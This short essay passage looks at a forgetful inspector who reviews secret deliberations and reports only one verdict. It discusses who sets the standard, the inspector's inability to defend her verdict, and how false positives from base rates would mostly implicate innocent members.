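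Having an inspector review the debate and then forget it would let citizens check whether members respect the conditions for secrecy, which Pitseys found impossible in closed talks. But someone inside the system would still choose the standard for judging the debate, and the inspector could not explain her verdict or defend it if challenged, because she would have forgotten the debate.

A single bit can also mislead. Suppose one session in a thousand involves misconduct, and inspectors catch 90 per cent of these but wrongly flag 1 per cent of the honest ones. Only about one flag in twelve would then be correct. Punishing members because of a flag would mostly punish the innocent, so people would need to open the record and investigate. The decision would be delayed while they did this, and the inspector's next copy would start on the following session.
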